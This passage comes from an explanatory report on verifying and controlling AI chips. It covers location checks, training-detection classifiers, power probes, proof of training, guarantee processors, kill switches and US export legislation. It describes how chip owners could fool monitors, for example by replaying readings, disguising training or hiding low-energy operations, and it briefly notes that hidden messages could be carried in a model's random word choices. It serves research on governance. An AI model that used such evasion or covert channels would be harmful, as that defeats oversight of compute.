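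Timing is another difficulty. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, while the signal travels for only a few milliseconds. If the running time varied by 1 per cent, or 29 milliseconds, the distance estimate would be uncertain by 4,350 kilometres. An owner who found a way to run the program 1 per cent faster would gain the same margin. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs a steady running time that nobody can shorten, but they tested only how well it recognised chips.

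Alpay and Alpay built another kind of fingerprint, based on how long each processing unit takes to reach parts of the chip's memory. It barely changed during six hours of heavy use on one chip, and it perfectly distinguished that chip from another. But the two chips were different products, so the result does not show that the fingerprint could distinguish two chips of the same model. The researchers argue that combining the fingerprint with timed signals would expose a machine that answers on another's behalf. In the B200 test, however, the timed reply came from a network port on the server, not from the computation that produces the fingerprint, so a dishonest owner might leave the server in place and pass the fingerprint task to a chip elsewhere.

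None of these experiments included a determined opponent. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* proposes an experiment that would. Lucid, which sells verification technology, wants to fit its system to two servers with eight H100 chips each and have an independent team try to defeat it. The team would attack three claims, including where the chips are running. The institute hosting the servers would set the test plan without showing it to Lucid first, and the results would be published even if the attacks succeeded.

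## How a chip could prove what it has computed

A chip that proves it is in Kuala Lumpur may still be doing forbidden work there. Many proposed rules on AI concern training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Using the finished model is called inference. The European Union places extra duties on makers of models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the multiplications and additions that make up most of the work. Ansari notes that such rules rely on developers' own figures, because the governments concerned have no independent technical way to check those figures.

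If each of the 4,000 chips outside Kuala Lumpur performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 72 days. If they spent that time answering customers' questions instead of training a model, they would not come near a limit on training, but the building would look the same.

Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Inference passes data through the model once. Training does the same, then works backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change, and updates the weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reason that training therefore takes three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. But an outsider reading the electricity meter does not know how much text the chips have processed, so they cannot tell training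 from inference on three times as much text.

### Counting operations on the chip

The debugging counters in Nvidia's H100 record floating-point operations, memory accesses, power and traffic to other chips, but a verifier would receive the readings through software that the chip's owner controls. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that the owner could report figures without measuring anything, or replay readings from a permitted job while a hidden one runs.

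Genuine readings from a chip can indicate what kind of work it is doing. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their statistical classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Over five rounds, they invented new ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier on the results. The classifier learned to detect every disguise once it had examples of it. In the last round, they designed disguises with access to the previous classifier's inner workings, and the retrained classifier's detection rate for disguises missing from its examples fell to between 43 and 87 per cent.

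A cloud company could use this method on customers who rent its chips, because the customers do not control the system that reports the readings. The method is harder to use on an owner who controls all the software. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the chip would then need a protected path for the readings, signatures that prevent substitution and replay, and a check at start-up that nobody has altered the monitoring program. Attestation offers a starting point for the signatures and the start-up check.

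Chipmakers could also build a new meter. Ansari describes a design with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each holding an allowance that falls as the chip works. The blocks would stop the chip when the allowance ran out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would add only 0.5 per cent to the H100's 80 billion transistors, but Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave enough room for defences against an attacker who analyses the chip's power use or disturbs its voltage. Neither this design nor a meter that only reports its count has a working prototype.

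Even a perfect count of operations would not show which operations went into which model. One analysis that Ansari cites found that an owner could split the 5.8 × 10²³ operations used to train the model BLOOM into 58 apparently separate jobs of 10²² each. A verifier needs evidence about the training itself to connect these jobs.

### Re-running part of the training

In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to provide that evidence. As Ansari describes the scheme, firmware on the chip would periodically save a snapshot of the model's weights, compute its hash, and store the hash or send it to a server that the verifier trusts. The owner would later declare how training had produced the snapshots. Because the hashes would already be recorded, the owner could not rewrite the training history after learning which part the inspectors wanted to check.

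Suppose a training run has 10,000 snapshots. An inspector picks number 4,117, confirms that the weights supplied by the owner match the recorded hash, runs the declared training step on the declared data, and checks whether the result matches snapshot 4,118. Checking 100 steps takes about 1 per cent of the original computation. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that if one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks of this kind have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

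Inspectors who did this on their own computers would obtain the owner's model, so Shavit suggested using a neutral cluster of computers that both sides trust. Such a cluster raises the same difficulties as a shared warhead detector. Zero-knowledge proofs would make the cluster unnecessary, but Shavit considered them too inefficient for training on this scale.

Re-running a computation honestly may also give a slightly different answer, because computers round numbers. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 gets 1,000, and still gets 1,000 after adding another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. Chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and small differences can grow over thousands of steps. The verifier must either control the order or tolerate some mismatch, which a cheater can exploit. Many language models are also designed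 to choose each word partly at random during inference. An owner could hide a message in those choices unless the verifier can reproduce them.

Baker and colleagues outline options for making inference repeatable. They also address duplicated operations, which make it harder to compare a meter's count with a declared job. Chips often calculate the same intermediate result twice because that is more efficient than storing it, so an accurate count can exceed the number of operations that the model strictly requires. An owner could use this as an excuse for hidden work. Verifiers would therefore need to estimate how efficiently the declared job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

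Re-running can confirm that the declared training took place, but it cannot rule out other training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting" as a way to close this gap. The 4,000 chips provide 2.88 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm that declared jobs used 2.7 million of these, the owner has 180,000 left, enough for about 2.6 × 10²³ operations. That is less than 3 per cent of the 10²⁵ limit, so no large hidden training run could have fitted into the month. An owner who hid the same amount every month would need more than three years to reach the limit.

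Existing prototypes are much smaller. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working system that runs a customer's training job and issues a signed record with hashes of the results, so anyone can check whether the results were changed later. The system handles simple classification and prediction tasks on tables and images. The customer submits the job to a platform that somebody else runs, so the system does not have to deal with an owner who controls the chips.

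### A trusted processor beside the AI chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes FlexHEG, a design that puts each AI chip, or a small group of them, in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor.

Suppose two chips are training a model together and the first has to send its weight changes to the second. The data go to the first chip's guarantee processor, which reads them, updates its record of the work, then encrypts and signs them. Anyone tapping the cable outside the enclosure would see only encrypted data. The second chip's guarantee processor checks the signature, decrypts the data and passes them to its chip. Thousands of devices could combine their records in this way into one signed statement, for example that a model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations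 to train, without revealing the exact number of operations or the weights.

If somebody breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger the deletion of all secrets, including the key that signs the statements. The device could also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties could design and make them.

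The same hardware could report a violation or prevent it. When a training run reaches the agreed limit, firmware written only for verification would let the run continue and sign a statement that it had passed the limit, while firmware written to enforce the rule would stop it. Whether the device verifies or restricts depends on its firmware, and the power to change that firmware could lie with anyone from the owner alone to a large majority of participating states.

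The proposal suggests that the guarantee processor could keep the devices up to date by blocking its chip unless the owner installs a firmware update every three months or so. Whoever signs the updates could then stop the chips by withholding one, even if the rules called only for reports. A buyer who wants a device without an off-switch would have to reject the update requirement as well as the enforcement rules.

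The guarantee processor also cannot detect why someone is running a program. A model searching for flaws in a bank's software does much the same computation whether its user wants to fix them or exploit them.

Nobody has yet built a full FlexHEG device and tested it against attacks, and Ansari notes that its effect on the AI chip's speed is unknown. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. The FlexHEG proposal allows several years to develop very strong physical security, but suggests early systems might use an adapted server network card and rely on locks, seals and cameras.

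### Measuring power from outside

A verifier who uses an instrument outside the chip does not have to trust the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen before. The most recognisable part of training was the weight update, which briefly lowers the chip's power draw.

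The researchers then tried to hide training in four ways. The most successful mixed inference with low-rank adaptation, which makes small updates to a limited set of added weights. They estimated that the classifier would detect this method 48 to 88 per cent of the time, a wide range because they had only 17 models to base it on. Adding a rule that looked specifically for the dip raised detection to at least 98 per cent. The four methods also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

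*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a different approach that needs no examples of forbidden work. The verifier records the current while the chip does its declared jobs, then raises an alarm when later readings look different. In a test on one H200, the method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but at that rate 4,000 chips would produce about 450 false alarms an hour.

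The owner could also corrupt the initial recording. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training altogether. It still detected undisguised training and raised no extra alarms, so an inspector who tested it with an ordinary training job would have thought it was working.

Power use is a poor guide to how much a chip has computed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that the same 16-bit operation on an A100 chip used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers involved. Hidden 8-bit operations could use as little as 0.51 picojoules each. If an owner declares 100 trillion 16-bit operations, an honest run might use 219 joules. By choosing numbers that take little energy to multiply, the owner could do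 the declared work with 110 joules and use the other 109 for about 214 trillion hidden 8-bit operations, and the meter would still show 219 joules.

The chip must also have time for the extra work. Allowing for this and for uncertainty about idle power, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that hidden work could in the worst case equal 1.16 times the chip's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed one because the hidden work can use 8-bit operations, which run faster. The worst case assumes that these operations multiply zeros, which accomplishes nothing. In tests, they hid work equal to 0.41 times that capacity without using more energy than an honest run might. The calculated limit falls to 0.071 if the verifier can re-run the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed, and can assume that the hidden work resembles two particular AI workloads. It falls to 0.059 if the verifier can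 also rule out the very low idle power of a chip that has not yet been loaded with any work. No verifier can yet reliably observe the clock speed of a chip that someone else controls.

### Recording network traffic

A network tap records what the chips send and receive. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting one on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. The owner could confirm that the tap was sending nothing else by using an optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre. Later the verifier could pick some hashes, and the owner would have to supply the original data for checking in a secure facility.

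The device would also rewrite unused parts of each message and even out its timing, since an owner could hide information in either. It would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out over the network unnoticed, but it would not detect the training inside the building. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying the model out on a disk.

A power sensor on each chip can reveal work that never leaves the building, but it cannot show which model or data the chip is using. A network tap preserves evidence of the data, but only of what crosses the cable. Researchers have tested current probes on real chips, while Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design for the tap. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

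Limits on networking can also restrict training. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. This would leave enough capacity for text but not for the weight changes that large training runs exchange. Ansari is sceptical because newer methods need much less communication. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections.

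### Combining independent checks

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in the chip, network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They intend each layer to be able to verify compliance by itself if fully developed. A state that had secretly altered its chips would also have to avoid detection by the external sensors and stop its engineers from revealing the change.

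The technical layers are less independent than this suggests. Network taps and power sensors both depend on guards to stop the owner from installing another cable or power supply, and on a trusted place to analyse the data. A flaw in the re-running method could also affect both. The staff layers have different weaknesses, because they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

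Harack and colleagues also combine technical checks with inspections and human sources. Their "digital perimeters" would keep a record of a cluster's traffic that the owner could not later change. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this proposal and the one from Baker and colleagues with six others. It lists no hardware limits or advance authorisation in Baker and colleagues' proposal, whereas Harack and colleagues include bandwidth limits, operating licences and official approval before training. All these methods apply to known chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider undeclared data centres the part of the problem most likely to become unmanageable.

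### How ready the methods are

Ansari's classification of 20 mechanisms, published in April 2026, gives a broader view of what engineers could use soon. Ansari collected proposals from the literature since 2022, merged those that overlapped, and rated them on a scale adapted from technology readiness levels. When sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
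|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud companies' records, site power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Location checks by software, chip registries |
| Requires R&D | Plausible but without a working prototype | Operation meters, proof of training, guarantee processors, off-switches |
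| Speculative | An idea without a clear way to build it | Requiring several parties' cryptographic approval before training starts |

Ansari then judged how well each mechanism would suit domestic regulation, a bilateral agreement, a multilateral treaty and voluntary action by companies. Ansari placed six at the core of a treaty system. Four of these are the examples in the "requires R&D" row, and the other two, inspection and controls on chipmaking equipment, were more advanced. Domestic regulators could do much more with existing methods, because they can demand records from cloud companies. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so they could miss secret progress.

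The rating for recognising training is somewhat out of date. Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate disguise, but the experiments with built-in readings and current probes have since tested this. A verifier with trustworthy readings can now support the claim that a particular chip is training a model. No comparable prototype can show that thousands of chips stayed below a limit on operations, or that a leading model came only from the declared data and code.

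Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access for inspectors can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors with temporary access to the owner's code could record how the chips behave during known jobs and use the recordings to interpret later power readings. They would have to make sure the owner was not running anything else at the time, as Kimpson's experiment showed.

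## The choice between locks and location checks on exported chips

Reliable ways to check what a chip computes are not yet available, but since 2025 Congress has debated a narrower question about exported chips. If a chip leaves its permitted location, it could either stop working or keep working while the US government learns that it has moved. By December 2026, lawmakers had nearly settled on the second option.

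### Locks proposed for AI chips

The simplest lock is the operating licence described earlier, with its expiring key. Geofencing adds a location requirement. Before each renewal, the chip would answer a timed location check, and if it answered too slowly, it would not get its next key.

A designer could also limit how chips link together. Chips sold as a set would use their keys to identify one another and block fast connections to any other chips, so a smuggler who collected small sets from 30 buyers could not combine them into one large machine. An honest owner could still use each set to run a finished model. This protection is weakening as developers find ways to train models over slower connections.

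Off-switches spread across the chip are meant for owners who will attack the lock itself. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how the thousands of security blocks mentioned earlier would act as such a switch. Each block controls a simple piece of circuitry that the chip needs, such as one that adds numbers or routes data, and works as follows:

1. When the chip powers up, the block's usage allowance is zero and the circuitry it controls does not work.
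2. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to whoever authorises use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the circuitry stops again.

The design uses licences that expire, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection.

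Most of a block's transistors are for checking signatures, and ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuitry beside them, and repeat the work on every chip. The main version of the block holds no secret keys, only a public key that cannot sign licences. With a location check, a laboratory that extracted the chip's private key could fake the chip's answers.

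Ansari calls enforcement embedded in hardware largely theoretical. Petrie acknowledges that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that replacing older chips, which would have no blocks, takes longer. Petrie mainly considers attacks by a secret private project with about $1 billion. A state with its own chipmakers and codebreakers is harder to defend against.

A lock can slow a chip instead of stopping it completely. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes circuits that do this by restricting a chip's use of its own fast memory. In simulations of an Nvidia A100 running calculations typical of language models, cutting one memory resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. Ma and Forzani designed the method to contain dangerous AI models, but a regulator could also use it on an owner who had missed a location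 check. With an 80 per cent reduction, the 4,000 chips outside Kuala Lumpur would do about as much work as 800, enough to keep some services running while the owner sorted out the problem.

### Acting before an investigation ends

The best argument for locks is that investigations are slow. Tom's Hardware reports that American and Singaporean authorities had been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year before Washington blacklisted it on 23 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times account that Commerce Department agents spent months on the case until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

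Suppose the 4,000 Malaysian chips went to Shanghai and the inquiry took a year. Without a lock, the chips could complete five training runs of 10²⁵ operations in that time, at the speed assumed earlier, and they would keep working even after the inquiry had established what happened. If they needed licences that lasted a month, they would stop within a month of the last renewal. The lock might also discourage smuggling, since a buyer in Shanghai would pay less for chips that could stop within weeks.

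But Petrie's design has the same weakness as the simple lock described earlier. Its requests would probably go through the owner, who could keep sending them from the Malaysian office while the chips were in Shanghai.

A geofence would close this gap. It would also require the owner, rather than an official, to act when a chip doesn't report its location. The chip would stop working until the owner could show that it was in the right place, whereas a chip with only a location check would keep running until an official intervened.

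That is hard on honest owners, because slow or missing answers often have innocent causes. If each chip had a one in 10,000 chance of failing to renew its licence on any given day, a training job that needs all 4,000 of its chips would have a 33 per cent chance of losing at least one that day. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that an owner with a broken connection has time to use a satellite link or even carry the data by hand. Longer licences mean fewer interruptions but give a smuggler more time with working chips.

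### Who else could stop the chips

Whoever issues the licences can stop every chip that depends on them. The Malaysian company would have to trust every American government for as long as it used the chips. Washington could withhold licences during a trade dispute unrelated to smuggling, and the company's customers would lose service even though nobody had broken a rule.

Theft of the signing key is a further danger, and the harm it could do depends on the design. If chips obeyed a signed order to shut down, a thief could disable lawful users' chips around the world. In Petrie's design, the thief could instead issue unlimited licences, which would let smuggled chips run freely. But an attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable all the chips that relied on it. Petrie proposes keeping backups of the key in several places, using different keys for different batches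 of chips, and requiring several independent parties to approve each licence.

Sharing control among several parties involves a trade-off between preventing theft and keeping lawful chips running. Suppose five governments each hold a key. If any three can approve a licence, a thief has to steal three keys, and lawful chips stop only if at least three governments refuse. If all five must approve, a thief has to steal all five keys, but any one government can stop the chips.

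Security researchers have objected to central control of this kind since at least the 1990s. In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let officials with the right keys decrypt them. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking the officials' access. A determined criminal could therefore have avoided the feature, while honest users would have had to trust the government with the keys. Ma and Forzani similarly criticize switches that shut down a whole chip as a single point of failure that would also interrupt harmless work.

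Despite these risks, a government might reasonably put locks in chips for its own military, since it would both own the chips and authorise their use. With exported chips, the buyer bears most of the risk of a wrongful shutdown and the seller's government gets most of the lock's benefit, so buyers with a choice of suppliers have a reason to go elsewhere.

### From Foster's plan to the Chip Security Act

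In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives and a former particle physicist, announced a plan that combined the two approaches. Regulators would have required exported chips to have a verification feature that made them trackable and a built-in restriction that kept them from starting up without a proper export licence.

The *Chip Security Act*, which Republican Bill Huizenga introduced in the House the same month, imposed only the first requirement, giving the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. The department also had to study further measures, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and then require any it judged appropriate, so a lock remained possible.

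A revised draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, dated 15 July 2025, moved away from locks. Under a new clause, nothing in the Act directed the Secretary of Commerce to require features that might hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch lets someone disable equipment remotely. The draft also listed audits and inventories among the acceptable security mechanisms, although its main requirement still referred to location verification.

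In June 2026 Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) replaced location verification in the main requirement with evidence of whether anyone had illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", a group that includes China.

| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
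| **Deadline for the main requirement** | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| **Evidence required** | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip |
| **Methods named** | None | Audits, inventories, company certificates, timed checks | Audits, inventories, company certificates, timed checks |
| **Kill switches and geofencing** | Not mentioned | The Act does not direct the Secretary to require them | The Act does not direct the Secretary to require them |

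Under the 2026 wording, an exporter might comply without any built-in feature. Inspectors could count the chips at the site, or an American-headquartered company that keeps continuous control of its chips could certify that it still has them all. The department could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, the Malaysian buyer might have to answer timed checks, while an American cloud company's Irish branch might only have to file certificates.

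This flexibility makes the law easier to carry out and helps owners who cannot connect their machines to an outside server. But a count alone is weak evidence against the kind of fraud alleged in the March 2026 indictment, in which inspectors saw replicas with transferred serial numbers. The department would have to use its discretion to require stronger evidence where the risk was high.

The 2026 version also allows the department's final rule to require a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is not in a forbidden country, after reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. The chip would keep working throughout, so an owner whose network failed would have to explain the gap, but its customers would not notice.

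### Into the defence bill

The Senate's version of the defence bill contained the Chip Security Act by early November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Foster was by then a co-sponsor of the Act and urged Congress to "get it across the finish line", although the Act, unlike the 2025 plan, had no provision to keep chips from starting. The White House had discussed the defence bill's export measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

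On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Act in the final defence package. Eastland reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, and that negotiators had barely changed it. The Act would require exported chips to have either location tracking or a way to monitor inventories. By 4 December Congress had not released the final text or voted on the package, so the details could still differ from the June amendment. The Act's prospects were good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

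### What the disclaimer leaves open

Under the clause on kill switches, nothing in the section may be construed to direct the Secretary to require them. This removes any duty to impose a kill switch but does not clearly forbid one. The June 2026 amendment also requires the department to assess improvements two years after enactment, including any suitable method of preventing unauthorised use, and allows it to mandate those it considers appropriate. A future Secretary who wanted geofencing could try to justify it under that power.

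The rest of the amendment offers little support for requiring a lock. Every mechanism it names produces evidence, and its catch-all category covers other ways to "verifiably demonstrate" that nobody has diverted a chip. A lock that showed nothing about a chip's location would not fit that category. The amendment also drops the 2025 bill's proposed study of ways to modify illicit chips. Still, an explicit rule that the Secretary "may not require" a lock would give more protection to a foreign buyer who feared one.

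### China and the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers to comply with American export limits. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips. The draft of 15 July had already disclaimed kill switches, but Foster's plan in May had linked tracking to a feature that would stop chips from starting, so Beijing had some reason to associate tracking with kill switches.

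The regulator published no evidence of a hidden function in the H20. China also had a commercial reason to raise doubts. Fortune (2025) reported in August that officials were pressing Chinese companies, particularly government-affiliated ones, to stop buying Nvidia's chips, and that Beijing would be happy for them to choose domestic alternatives such as Huawei's. The summons shows that merely discussing a lock can give a rival government grounds to discourage purchases. Because China had this commercial motive, the summons does not show how much its officials feared American control of the chips.

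Nvidia replied in August that its chips do not have kill switches and that no government should require them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). When Nvidia announced its monitoring software that December, it repeated the denial, extended it to hardware tracking, and stressed that installing the software was optional for customers. A Chinese buyer cannot easily confirm such denials.

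The dispute could return if sales to China resume. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since halted shipments of its H200. Under the June 2026 amendment, even chips legally sold to China would need a security mechanism. A location check would show whether those chips were where their licences allowed. It would also give an American agency regular information about computers inside China, which Beijing might not accept.

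### Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud companies

Nvidia long resisted mandatory tracking. In May 2025, Huang said that the countries and companies buying its systems "monitor themselves very carefully", according to Fortune. Eastland notes that Nvidia and other members of an industry group later described chip tracking as untested and possibly infeasible.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. It had already made the software a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came three days before Huang faced the Senate Banking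 Committee and after weeks of criticism over Megaspeed, so political pressure probably explains the timing better than any technical discovery.

The requirement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it does not show that Nvidia can locate a chip whose owner is trying to hide it. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's tracking software estimates a chip's location from its own readings and network delays, but it runs as an agent that the customer installs. The requirement also leaves out foreign buyers that are not neoclouds. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply. Its obvious sanction is to refuse further sales, which could deter companies that want more chips but would matter little to one set up to smuggle a single shipment.

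Supporters of tracking argue that it could help honest buyers as well as investigators. The original Chip Security Act said that security mechanisms could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to more countries. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rules could slow business with buyers who had already passed background checks, though it was too early to know. He would readily adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped get approval. This is only one seller's view, but it suggests that some companies would accept monitoring in exchange for access. Persuading buyers to accept a lock would be harder, because they would also risk losing the use of their chips.

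### Whether a location check is a back door

A back door is a way into a system that bypasses its normal protections, usually without the owner's knowledge. A simple timed check is not one. The verifier learns only which chip answered and how far away it could be. The exchange does not let the verifier read the owner's models or change how the chip works, and the owner can watch or block the messages.

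Critics have better grounds to worry about how the feature might change. Nvidia's chips check at start-up that their firmware is genuine, so owners depend on Nvidia for updates. The company could issue an update that fixed a security flaw and also added a lock, and owners who needed the fix would have to accept the lock. Nvidia has this power whether or not its chips support location checks. A tracking law would also give a government an established role in deciding what the chips must do, which makes the disclaimer's loose wording more important.

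The location data could also cause harm even without a back door. The June 2026 amendment lets the Commerce Department keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. A foreign intelligence service that stole this record could use it to locate the world's AI data centres outside the United States. The amendment directs the department to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops the later improvements, but includes no such direction for the record itself.

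The objection is therefore wrong about a location check that does only what its designers describe. It is persuasive because buyers have difficulty confirming that the check does nothing else. Publishing the software and letting the owner relay the messages would help, and Nvidia has already published the code of its monitoring agent. Buyers would still have to trust the chip's own firmware, as they do today.

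### Customers who never touch the chips

All 4,000 chips could pass a location check from the building outside Kuala Lumpur while a company in Beijing used them over the internet. A lock based on location would not prevent this either, because the chips would be inside the permitted area.

Chinese companies had good reason to rent computing power abroad. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an American rule of October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power. Demand then grew in neighbouring countries, where new data centres could serve Chinese customers without any chips being shipped to China.

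The American rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides certain companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country on a restricted list. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100 chips. If the Malaysian chips were H100s, renting 1,000 of them to the Beijing company would exceed the limit.

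Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts data centres together if they share resources, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work between them. The rule's provision on later changes in use applies even to an operator that took no part in the original sale. Centres that already provided this much computing power have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

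The evidence for compliance comes mainly from paperwork. The National Law Review reports that exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If a data centre will not give enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before selling. A customer that hid its Chinese parent behind a company in Singapore might pass these checks, and no signature from a chip would reveal the parent. Cloud companies can use readings from their chips to recognise training, but not to identify who ultimately benefits from it.

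The rule may also face a legal challenge. The Bureau maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals. But WilmerHale points out that the Bureau had earlier advised that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. Nvidia has said it will follow the new rule and has asked Congress to give it a firmer legal basis. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the December defence package, has remote-access provisions that could do this.

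Nvidia had reportedly told cloud companies to provide at least 51 per cent of their computing services to customers outside China. Under that condition, a centre with 4,000 H100s could still have provided up to 1,960 of them to Chinese customers, more than twice the number at which the new rule requires a licence.

A location check cannot identify remote users, but the new rule gives governments more reason to use one. Chinese companies had less need to smuggle advanced chips while they could rent them openly in Malaysia. If the rule makes renting harder, some buyers will be willing to pay more for chips they can run in China, and smugglers will have more to gain from moving them there.

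## When evidence is enough to change behaviour

A smuggler who stands to gain more from moving chips to China will accept more risk. A location check increases that risk, but whether it deters the smuggler also depends on the penalty.

### The deterrence condition

Iklé put this point in words in 1960, and it also fits in one line. Let *p* be the chance that the verifier detects a violation, *L* the penalty that follows, and *G* the gain, which the violator keeps even if caught. A violator who weighs only the expected result will hold back if

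*p* × *L* > *G*.

The figures in the following examples are illustrative. Suppose the Malaysian company could make $8 million by secretly selling 400 of its 4,000 chips. If it faces a 30 per cent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $8 million ÷ 0.3, or about $27 million, to deter the sale. If surprise requests to return chips raise the chance to 88 per cent, a penalty of just over $9 million is enough. But if the most a shell company can lose is $5 million, even certain detection won't deter it from making the same sale.

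Governments disagree about how high *p* needs to be. Krass contrasted a verifier who wants a 90 per cent chance of detecting a secret nuclear test with one who reasons that a 30 per cent chance would deter a violator. Under the formula, 30 per cent is enough if the penalty is more than 3.3 times the gain. Krass doubted that anyone could measure the political cost of getting caught, so the formula is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for calculating a figure to put in a treaty.

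A verifier can also try to reduce the gain from cheating. The American negotiator Paul Nitze used this argument to defend the INF Treaty in a December 1987 speech, which appears in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union could hide a missile, but argued that it could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States detecting it, so it could not keep a militarily significant force. The argument works less well for AI chips, because a buyer can use smuggled chips every day inside an ordinary building.

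### Checking a random sample

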